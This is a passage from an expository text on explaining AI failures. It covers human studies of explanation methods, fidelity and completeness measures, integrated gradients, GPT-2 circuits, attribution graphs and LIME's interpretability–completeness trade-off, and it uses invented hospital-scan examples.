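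The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should produce high ratings for the sound model and low ones for the flawed model.

| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people without a warning, every explanation method lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, but no group clearly rejected it. Influence functions lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model, which fits the fact that TCAV can reveal a signal only if somebody thinks to test for it. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though,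 and people who had a warning but no explanation gave the flawed model a higher median than the sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer, without human readers. Saliency methods could highlight a visible tag even when the network did not rely on it, which might lead someone to reject a sound model. When the signal was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even if the researchers knew what to look for.

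These findings are a serious problem for anyone investigating a failure, since the investigator usually does not know the cause at the start. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. If so, those explanations contain the necessary information, but a person with no particular suspicion might not notice it.

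### Explanations that help people choose a repair

Explanations worked better when they stated the cause of a failure in words. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed 45 people videos of a simulated robot fetching objects in a kitchen. Each participant watched three successful attempts and twelve failures. After each failure, they identified the action that had gone wrong and chose a way to fix the problem.

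One group received no explanation. A second received an action-based explanation, such as "Could not detect the desired object". A third received a context-based explanation that added the cause, for example that something was hiding the object, or that the object was not where the robot was looking. Both causes stop the same action, but the first requires someone to clear the view and the second requires someone to find the object.

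Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action. People given context-based explanations chose the right repair significantly more often than either of the other groups. But the two groups with explanations did not differ significantly in how confident they were about which action had failed, so a developer who measured only confidence would not have learned which explanation led to better repairs.

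The researchers had simulated every failure, so they knew its cause and could write a correct explanation. They also trained a network to write context-based explanations from data about the robot and its surroundings. It produced exactly the right phrase 89.7% of the time, but it described 19.6% of motor failures as normal movement. The experiment with people does not show what they would do with an explanation that reported no failure.

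### Newer studies, with language models

These experiments used small models, image classifiers and a simulated robot. Today many people get explanations from language models, which can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. Palod and colleagues tested the effect of such arguments by asking 125 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most participants could not solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

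Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), the third saw a summary of the trace, and the fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
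|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. But people who read the trace accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers about as often. With every kind of explanation, a smaller share of the answers people accepted were wrong than with no explanation.

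People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about seven percentage points below that of the group with no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this gap could easily be due to chance. The result is promising but needs to be tested in a larger study.

People were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model wrote that argument after the AI had answered. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of the answers in the study were correct. They were right in 55.8% of these judgements, compared with 66.7% when they did not find the trace helpful. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a way to count such cases by classing an explanation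 as misleading if the user finds it helpful but then misjudges whether the prediction is correct.

The effect also depended on what the reader knew. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time, 47.4% of judgements were right with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments for and against. Among those who said they already knew the answer, the figures were 80.0% and 61.5%. The subgroups are small, but the results suggest that an explanation can help some readers but distract others.

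In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), people's preferences were also an unreliable guide to which explanations helped them catch errors. The study showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error inserted into some of the examples. The most popular format, which 26% of participants preferred, presented a plan before carrying it out. Participants found the wrong step in 57.1% of the flawed examples in this format and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct ones. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which 22% preferred, they found the wrong step in 95.5% of the flawed examples and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct ones.

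However, participants also rated step-by-step reasoning the easiest to understand, so their opinions were not always misleading. The percentages are rough because each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so a few different answers would have changed the false-alarm rates considerably.

Kruschel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could help people find a model's errors. They deliberately trained a transparent model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also question a chatbot, while the others had written questions and answers. Participants later had to choose, from six options, the conditions in which the model was most wrong. They were right about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for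 random guessing, and the chatbot made no significant difference.

The participants' own predictions were still more accurate than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121. This result seems more encouraging than those of the apartment experiments, but the researchers had told participants that the model was imperfect and given them 16 practice cases with feedback. Participants may also have used common sense about cycling. Because everyone saw the charts, the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

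Other recent evidence is more favourable. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) explained predictions by showing people similar examples, selected using the features that most influenced the model's predictions. This helped non-experts judge whether a prediction was right. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of experiments on people working with AI, found that AI improved human performance more when it provided an explanation. On average, though, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The review covers performance on whole tasks, so an explanation could raise the average by encouraging people to accept good advice, even if it did not help them catch bad advice.

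The newer studies support the main lessons of the older experiments. People's preferences and feelings of understanding do not reliably show whether they can find errors, and what an explanation contains matters more than whether one is given. None of the newer studies repeats the 2022 comparison between people who knew what to suspect and people who did not, so it remains uncertain whether current explanations help someone discover an unexpected fault.

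### Choosing the reader, the decision and the test

A developer who claims that an explanation of a failure is interpretable has to specify who will read it and what that person has to decide. In the case of the husky that the classifier labelled as a wolf, the user has to decide whether to accept the label. A suitable test would give users both right and wrong labels and measure how many of each they accept. It needs both because a user who rejects every label catches every error. The photographs should also be hard enough that users cannot recognise the animal on their own.

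An engineer who has to decide what to repair should be tested on both flawed and sound models, without being told about the snow beforehand. She passes if she identifies the flawed model's reliance on snow, does not report a similar fault in the sound one, and chooses a repair that works, such as adding photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. An auditor who wants to know whether the fault affects other pictures needs a simulation test, in which he predicts the classifier's labels for new photographs with different backgrounds.

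In each case, a comparison group should do the same task without the explanation. An explanation may pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, "The snow raised the score for wolf" may be enough for a user to reject the label without showing an engineer what to repair.

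## Completeness, and how to measure what an explanation leaves out

Completeness is a relation between an explanation and a system, so researchers can often measure it without involving readers. The measures vary with the kind of explanation, but most tend to average over inputs that the system largely handles correctly. An explanation can therefore score well on them and still leave out the cause of a failure.

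### Fidelity, and a hospital marker

Fidelity is the usual measure for a proxy model. It is the share of inputs on which the proxy gives the same output as the network. If f is the network and g is the proxy, then for N inputs:

fidelity = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / N

Gilpin and colleagues find proxy models attractive partly because their complexity can be measured, for instance by counting the features they use. Researchers can then compare methods by the fidelity they achieve at a given complexity. For a local method like LIME, the inputs used to measure fidelity should be close to the one it explains.

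Suppose a network labels 10,000 medical scans "diseased" or "healthy" and gets 200 wrong. In 180 of the errors, the patient is healthy but the network labels the scan "diseased" because it carries a hospital's marker. The marker appears on 600 scans, and the network labels them all "diseased". The other 420 patients with marked scans are diseased, so the network is right about them. The remaining 20 errors have other causes. These numbers are invented, but networks trained on real chest X-rays have relied on similar markers.

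Explanation A is that the network follows the signs of disease. A proxy built on this explanation always gives the correct label. Explanation B is that the network follows the signs of disease, except that it outputs "diseased" whenever the marker is present. The table shows how many scans each explanation matches the network on.

| Scans | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9,800 (98%) | 9,980 (99.8%) |
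| The 600 with the marker | 420 (70%) | 600 (100%) |
| The 200 failures | 0 (0%) | 180 (90%) |

Explanation A has a fidelity of 98% but predicts none of the network's failures. It is a proxy that always gives the right answer, so it disagrees with the network exactly when the network is wrong, and its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% would also raise the fidelity to 99.9%, but explanation A would still predict none of the failures.

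Overall fidelity separates the two explanations by only 1.8 percentage points, while fidelity on the failures separates them by 90. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation accounts for failures therefore have to measure it on the failures as well as on average:

failure fidelity = (number of failures where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of failures)

Both versions of fidelity compare only outputs, not the reasons for them. Suppose all 600 marked scans came from an old machine that produces grainy pictures, and no other scan is grainy. The explanation "the network outputs 'diseased' whenever the picture is grainy" would then match the network on exactly the same scans as explanation B. To find out which explanation is true, an engineer would have to change the scans, for example by covering the marker and leaving the grain.

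### Attributions that add up

Saliency maps do not predict labels, so they have no fidelity in this sense. For some saliency maps, "completeness" means that the amounts assigned to the parts of the input add up to the change in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients, a method with this property, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

The method corrects a fault in maps that measure how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. For example, a network with a single input, x, might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, a tiny change in x has no effect on the output, so the map assigns x zero importance, even though x alone raised the output.

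Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input called the baseline, such as a black picture, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the effect of tiny changes along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each feature. If F is the network, x is the input and x′ is the baseline, feature i receives:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input case, with a baseline of 0, the effect is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives x an attribution of 1. This equals the change in the output, as the completeness axiom requires:

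Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this a "sanity check" that the accounting is fairly comprehensive. It does catch maps that fail to account for a change in the output, but it is a bookkeeping rule. A small invented case shows how little it guarantees. Let s be 1 if a scan contains signs of disease and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if it carries the marker and 0 if not. Two networks combine them differently:

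F(s, m) = s + m − sm

G(s, m) = (s + m)/2

For a diseased patient whose scan has the marker, both networks output 1. With a baseline of s = 0 and m = 0, integrated gradients assigns ½ to the signs and ½ to the marker in both networks, which add up to the full output. But for a healthy patient whose scan has the marker, F outputs 1, making the hospital error with full confidence, while G outputs an undecided 0.5. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the diseased patient's attributions, because they are the same for both networks. An engineer would have to run the method again on the misread scan, where it would correctly assign F's whole output to the marker.

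More than one set of attributions can also be complete for the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns 1 to the first number and 0 to the second. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of switching features from their baseline values to their actual ones, assigns ½ to each. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems somewhat subjective.

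They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies completeness and several other axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews this proof and later ones, and cautions that the method still rests on assumptions because the proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The user must also choose a baseline, x′. If the baseline is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black marker would receive no attribution even if the network relied on it, and the attributions would still add up to the correct total.

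Integrated gradients also gives identical attributions for any two networks that produce the same outputs for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the attributions do not depend on unimportant details of how a network is built. But the method could not distinguish the two-neuron network that computes an absolute value from a network that squares the number and takes the square root, so an engineer who needs to find the faulty step has to look inside the network.

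### Whether a set of concepts is enough

One way to look inside is to identify directions in a network's internal activity that match concepts people recognise. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how many of the network's correct answers a set of such concepts could recover. They first score how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input. A small extra network converts these scores back into the kind of activity that the original network uses, and the later layers of the original network then produce a label. The completeness score is:

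η = (a_concepts − a_random) / (a_network − a_random)

Here a_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores alone, a_network is the original network's accuracy, and a_random is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they give the same accuracy as the whole network.

Yeh and colleagues tested a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They found four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97. Assuming that guessing is right half the time, this score means the concepts alone gave the correct label for about 89% of reviews. Frequent words for one concept included "worst" and "awful", and for another "excellent" and "wonderful". To test these concepts, the researchers added phrases typical of the first to the end of every test review, which lowered the network's average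 score from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding phrases typical of the second raised it to 0.678.

The score applies to the whole set of concepts, and omitting just one can reduce it to zero. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of switches are on, where each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Someone who knows the state of all but one of the switches can only guess the output. A list of concepts that each seem important may therefore still be insufficient.

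For failures, the formula has a more serious problem, because it compares the concepts' answers with the true labels and not with the network's outputs. Suppose that concepts describing the signs of disease are enough to label all 10,000 scans correctly. The network is right on 98% of them, so the completeness score is:

(1.00 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) ≈ 1.04

The concepts would appear more than complete even though they omit the marker, which causes 90% of the errors. Adding the marker would not raise the score, because all the labels are already correct.

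Researchers could avoid this by replacing the true labels with the network's outputs. The concepts would then score 0.96 without the marker and 0.996 with it, which puts them in the right order, but the difference is still small. Yeh and colleagues also calculate their score separately for each class, and researchers could do the same for the failures. They would have to replace the labels first, because concepts that perfectly reproduced the network's mistakes would have an accuracy of zero against the true labels.

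### Circuits and their backups

A circuit is a more detailed explanation than a list of concepts, because it identifies the parts of the network that carry out a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes a sentence with the right name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should write "Mary". The paper found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

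To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off every attention head outside it. They did this by replacing each head's activity with its average over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names, so the head no longer carried useful information about which name to choose. They then measured F, the average difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. It was 3.56 for the whole model M, and the circuit C came within 0.46 of it:

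|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so it does not show that the circuit works the way they describe.

The circuit might also leave out spare parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one of them. An explanation that mentions only C₁ matches the model perfectly. But if researchers switch off C₁ in both the explanation and the model, the explanation predicts that the behaviour will stop, and it continues because of C₂. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests for such omissions. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the following "incompleteness score" should be small:

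|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

C∖K is the circuit without those parts, and M∖K is the model without them. The precaution was necessary because GPT-2 small has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, other heads took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers added eight of these backups to the circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and every incompleteness score was small. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads one at a time to K, the set of removed heads, and found scores as high as 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56. So when some combinations of heads were removed, the circuit matched the model's behavior very poorly.

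The results also depend on how researchers switch parts off. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part that has the same nonzero activity across the test data. Setting that activity to zero could make a circuit that omits the part look very bad, while replacing it with the part's activity on another input would make no difference.

Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), defines a looser test of completeness. Researchers choose a measure of the behaviour and replace everything outside the explanation with values from a baseline distribution. If the measure stays the same, the explanation is approximately complete for that behaviour and that kind of replacement. This is close to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, and an explanation that included only C₁ would pass. A claim that a circuit is "complete" therefore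 means little unless the researchers specify which test the circuit passed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Zhao warns that passing the test does not prove that an explanation is the only one, since several circuits may produce the same behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' results, for example, a simpler circuit without the backups and some other heads matched the whole model about as well as their full circuit did. The simpler circuit did worse when they switched off random subsets or whole groups, but they found similarly large gaps in both circuits when they searched for the worst case.

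The parts researchers find can also depend on how they search. They may break one part of a working model and see whether the output gets worse, or restore one part of a disrupted model and see whether the output recovers. Breaking one part has no effect if either of two parts is enough (an OR gate), and restoring one has no effect if both are necessary (an AND gate). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two methods to recover both kinds of gate, along with "ADDER" gates. It finds that OR gates typically connect backup paths, which researchers would miss if they only broke parts.

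A circuit may also fit only the sentences researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits on several versions of the task with names. With one automated search method, a circuit found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on another version, labelled "letter", scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on them. The scores are low and the circuits kept only 5% of the connections, so the results may be due more to a weak search than to the model having many good circuits. They still give researchers a reason to test a circuit on new kinds of input before using it to explain failures on those inputs.

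If a model handles different versions of a task in different ways, no single circuit can be complete for all of them. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes assessing a model by how consistently it uses one circuit.

### Testing a circuit on failures

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. The circuit identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so they wrote passages that repeated the right name too. In one, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and the model must then name the person John gave milk to. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

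The explanation correctly predicted behaviour outside the data that produced it, which is good evidence that it captures something real. But it did not fully explain the new errors. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that did not occur in the original sentences. Wang and colleagues also note that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit.

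Other failures were not part of the analysis. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the same kind, in which the object given was one of eight. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. They counted a success only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. Some of the failures may therefore be cases where the model wrote neither name. A measure that compares only the two names could miss these cases, so an explanation could be complete by that measure and still leave them out.

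Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", which are often easier to interpret than neurons. One feature, which a language model had labelled as referring to cryptographic keys, was active in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. The natural explanation was that the model confused house keys with encryption keys.

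That explanation failed when tested. If the feature had caused the failures, removing its contribution should have raised accuracy on the prompts with keys, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five random sets of prompts, the failures with keys persisted, but this feature was the strongest predictor in only one set. The feature predicted failures well because it detected the word "keys". The researchers did not find the true cause, which may lie in an earlier layer or in several features together. High failure fidelity therefore does not establish a cause, just as it could not distinguish the hospital marker from the grainy pictures.

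### Error terms in attribution graphs

Researchers usually have to run separate tests to find what an explanation leaves out, but an attribution graph shows part of what it omits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces a model's blocks of neurons with features that people can interpret more easily, then traces how the features influence one another and the output.

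For an 18-layer model, the best version of the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original predicted correctly on all the test prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how well the features reproduce the model's mistakes.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by adding the difference between the original's activity and the reconstruction. If y is the output of a block of neurons and ŷ is the reconstruction from features, the error term e is what remains:

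y = ŷ + e

With these terms added, and with some other quantities held at their values from the original, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, like the totals in integrated gradients, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. The useful information is in the size of the error terms. These terms appear in the graph as nodes that influence features and outputs but have no inputs, so the graph can show that an error term pushed the model towards a token but not what caused it to do so.

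Suppose a model writes a wrong token, and the direct influences in favour of that token add up to 5. If features contributed 3 and error terms contributed 2, then 40% of the direct influence is unexplained. The real gap may be larger, because error terms can also activate some of the features that contributed the other 3. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each error term on every feature and output, so an investigator can check how much of a wrong answer comes from error terms.

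Error terms do not capture everything a graph leaves out. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. In one case, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced the letters to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected the attention patterns. If a model failed because it attended to the wrong word, the cause could be absent from the graph even if all the error terms were small.

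People also need a smaller graph than the method first produces, since the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose 20% of the behaviour explained. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The corrected replacement might produce the same output as the original model by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial letter, as the graph predicted. Results across prompts generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

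### When the description of a feature is at fault

A graph or circuit made of features is only as good as the descriptions of those features. There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers often have language models write the descriptions and other language models score them. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts, the feature that responded to "keys" responded to ordinary keys, but its description was about cryptographic keys and had an average score of 96 out of 100.

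A low score does not reveal whether the description is bad or the feature has no clear meaning to describe. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a system that helps experts to separate these cases. The experts examine text that activates each feature, together with descriptions from three language models and automatic scores for each. They then put the feature into one of five categories:

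| Category | What the experts find | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The descriptions match what activates the feature | None |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Description |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | Description |
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to text with no coherent pattern | Feature |
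| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Features |

Developers might improve a bad description by giving the language models new instructions, but to fix a bad feature they have to retrain the autoencoder that produced it. Some problems can't be seen in any single description. One expert found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description was faithful, and the arbitrary gap appeared only when the expert compared the two features.

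Three experts each used the system for about two hours on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, a Google language model. They judged 45% to 51% of the features well explained. Another 43% to 46% had noisy activation, so most of the problems were in the features, not the descriptions. A comparison method that used only automatic scores classified 58% of noisy features as well explained.

These percentages are rough, because each expert placed only about 100 features in a final category by hand and a simple classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both the experts' and the classifier's labels with a reference set labelled by a language model and one of the researchers. They used macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. All three experts found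 that noisy activation was the main problem, and this finding is more reliable than the category assigned to any particular feature.

### What completeness requires when a system fails

An explanation of a pattern of failures should predict those failures without predicting ones that do not happen. The explanation "the network always gives the wrong label" predicts all 200 errors in the hospital example, but it is wrong about the other 9,800 scans. Explanation B predicts errors on 180 scans, and the network mislabels all of them.

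The test should also include failures that nobody used in writing the explanation. Someone could claim that the network follows the signs of disease except on 200 listed scans. This explanation would have perfect fidelity on the 10,000 scans and on the failures. But if the hospital sent 100 new scans of healthy patients, all with the marker, it would predict no errors, while explanation B would predict 100.

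To show that the marker is the cause, an engineer should cover it on some of the misread scans and add it to scans of healthy patients that the network labelled correctly. If explanation B is right, covering the marker should change most "diseased" labels to "healthy", and adding it should change most "healthy" labels to "diseased". Similar scans with a blank patch in the same place would help show that the network responds to the marker and not to any change in the picture.

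The explanation also has to cover some correct answers, as the rule that snow means wolf did. According to explanation B, the network would have given the 420 diseased patients with marked scans the same label even if they had been healthy, so the fault affects those 420 scans as well as the 180 errors, or 600 in total.

Finally, anyone who explains a model's failures should report how many the explanation does not cover. Zhao points out that an explanation of average behaviour can miss a part of the model that becomes active only on rare or adversarial inputs, and recommends stress tests to expose such parts. Explanation B leaves 20 errors unexplained. If the network labelled diseased patients "healthy" in those cases, the 20 errors could be more dangerous than the 180 that the marker caused.

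## The trade-off between interpretability and completeness

Explanation B, that the hospital network follows the signs of disease except when a marker is present, leaves 20 of the 200 errors unexplained. An engineer could cover them by adding conditions, but each one would make the explanation longer and harder to follow. Gilpin and colleagues consider this trade-off the main challenge in explaining AI systems, because the most accurate explanations are hard to interpret and the easiest ones often do not help predict what a system will do.

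### The curve from simplest to fullest

A network can respond to thousands of details, but a reader can keep only a few in mind, so a short explanation has to leave details out. How much fidelity it loses depends on which ones. In the hospital example, adding the marker to explanation A raises fidelity from 98% to 99.8%, which leaves 20 errors. If each has its own cause, covering them all takes 20 more conditions, each of which raises fidelity by only 0.01 percentage points. The resulting explanation matches the network on every scan, but few people would read it to the end.

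Plotting the completeness of these explanations against their simplicity gives a curve. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve, from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. Comparing methods at a single point can mislead, because one might give the better explanation when it can use only two conditions and another might do better with twenty. DeepRED, for example, turns a network into a decision tree that can match the network closely but can be very large.

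Gilpin and colleagues also want systems to offer people more detailed descriptions, even if these are harder to understand. They point out that an explanation can be complete about one critical characteristic without covering every decision. For example, a short explanation of how the hospital network responds to the marker could give an engineer everything about that fault without covering how the network recognises disease.

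### How LIME sets the balance

LIME, the method that explains one output with a simple local formula, treats the trade-off as a minimisation problem. Ribeiro and colleagues write it as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the network, x is the input and g is a candidate proxy from a family G, such as linear formulas or decision trees. L measures how much the proxy disagrees with the network near x. Ω measures the proxy's complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a formula. The explanation, ξ(x), is the proxy with the lowest sum of L and Ω.

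For a photograph, LIME compares the network and the proxy on each greyed-out copy. If f(z) is the network's score for a copy z, and g(z′) is the proxy's score for the matching list of visible patches, LIME squares the difference between them and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the distance D between the copy and the original:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The number σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME repeats this for all the copies and adds up the results:

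L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Suppose the network scores two copies at 0.8 each and the proxy scores them at 0.6, so the squared difference is 0.04 for both. A copy at a distance of σ/2 has a weight of 0.78 and adds 0.031 to L. A copy at a distance of 2σ has a weight of 0.018 and adds 0.0007, so the proxy can be wrong about it with almost no effect on L.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a hard limit on the number of features, although the formula seems to imply a penalty for each extra one. They set Ω to zero for a proxy with at most K features and to infinity for any other, so adding features up to the limit carries no penalty, and no gain in accuracy can justify exceeding it. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so LIME first selects K features with a standard statistical method and then fits their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested adapting K to what a user can handle, but kept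 it constant within each experiment. A recent review, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), still presents the general formula as LIME's way of balancing local fidelity with interpretability.

Even the best proxy under the limit may be poor. If the network's behaviour is complicated even close to x, no short linear formula will describe it well. Patches also cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is not confined to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how faithful the proxy is and show the user this estimate. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) points out that LIME also does not ensure that the proxy gives x the same label as the network. A proxy that outputs "husky" for the photograph that the network labelled "wolf" cannot explain the network's mistake.

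A short explanation can still be enough if it contains the cause of the failure. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the wolf classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before they saw LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### What a penalty for complexity can remove

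The hospital example can be put in the same form as LIME's objective, with a price λ for each condition:

cost = disagreement + λ × (number of conditions)

Explanation A has one condition, the signs of disease, and disagrees with the network on 2% of all scans. Explanation B adds the marker as a second condition and disagrees on 0.2%. Which explanation is better depends on whether the gain in completeness outweighs the loss of interpretability from the extra condition.

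| Scans used to measure disagreement | Cost of A | Cost of B | B has the lower cost if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.020 + λ | 0.002 + 2λ | 0.018 |
| The 200 failures | 1.0 + λ | 0.1 + 2λ | 0.9 |

Suppose a developer sets λ to 0.05. On all scans, A has a lower score than B (0.070 versus 0.102), so the method selects A and omits the marker that caused 90% of the errors. On the failures alone, B has the lower score (0.20 versus 1.05), so the method selects B and keeps the marker.

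The highest penalty at which B is preferred is 50 times as high on the failures because only one scan in 50 is a failure. Suppose a network gets a share e of its inputs wrong, and an extra condition accounts for a share s of those errors without changing anything else. The condition lowers the average disagreement by e × s, which here is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. If errors were ten times rarer but had the same causes, the condition would be worth keeping only at a penalty below 0.0018. A method that minimises average disagreement is therefore more likely to omit the cause of a failure when that failure is rare.

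LIME can avoid this problem when someone runs it on a misread scan, because it compares the proxy with the network only on altered copies of that scan. If a healthy patient's scan carries the marker, the network labels the copies "diseased" when the marker is visible and "healthy" when it is greyed out, so a proxy that uses only the marker would match those labels. But someone has to find the misread scan first, and the explanation would not show that the marker affects 600 scans.

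If disagreement were measured only on failures, the explanation that the network is always wrong would score well. Developers could instead plot one curve for all inputs and another for failures. Adding the marker would barely change the first curve but would raise the second steeply, which would show readers the purpose of the extra condition.

### Whether fuller explanations overwhelm people

Penalizing complex explanations assumes that people understand shorter ones better. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013) by separately varying how truthful the explanations were and how much they covered.

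Their 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes, picked artists they played often, and used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Participants received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. The four groups saw different explanations:

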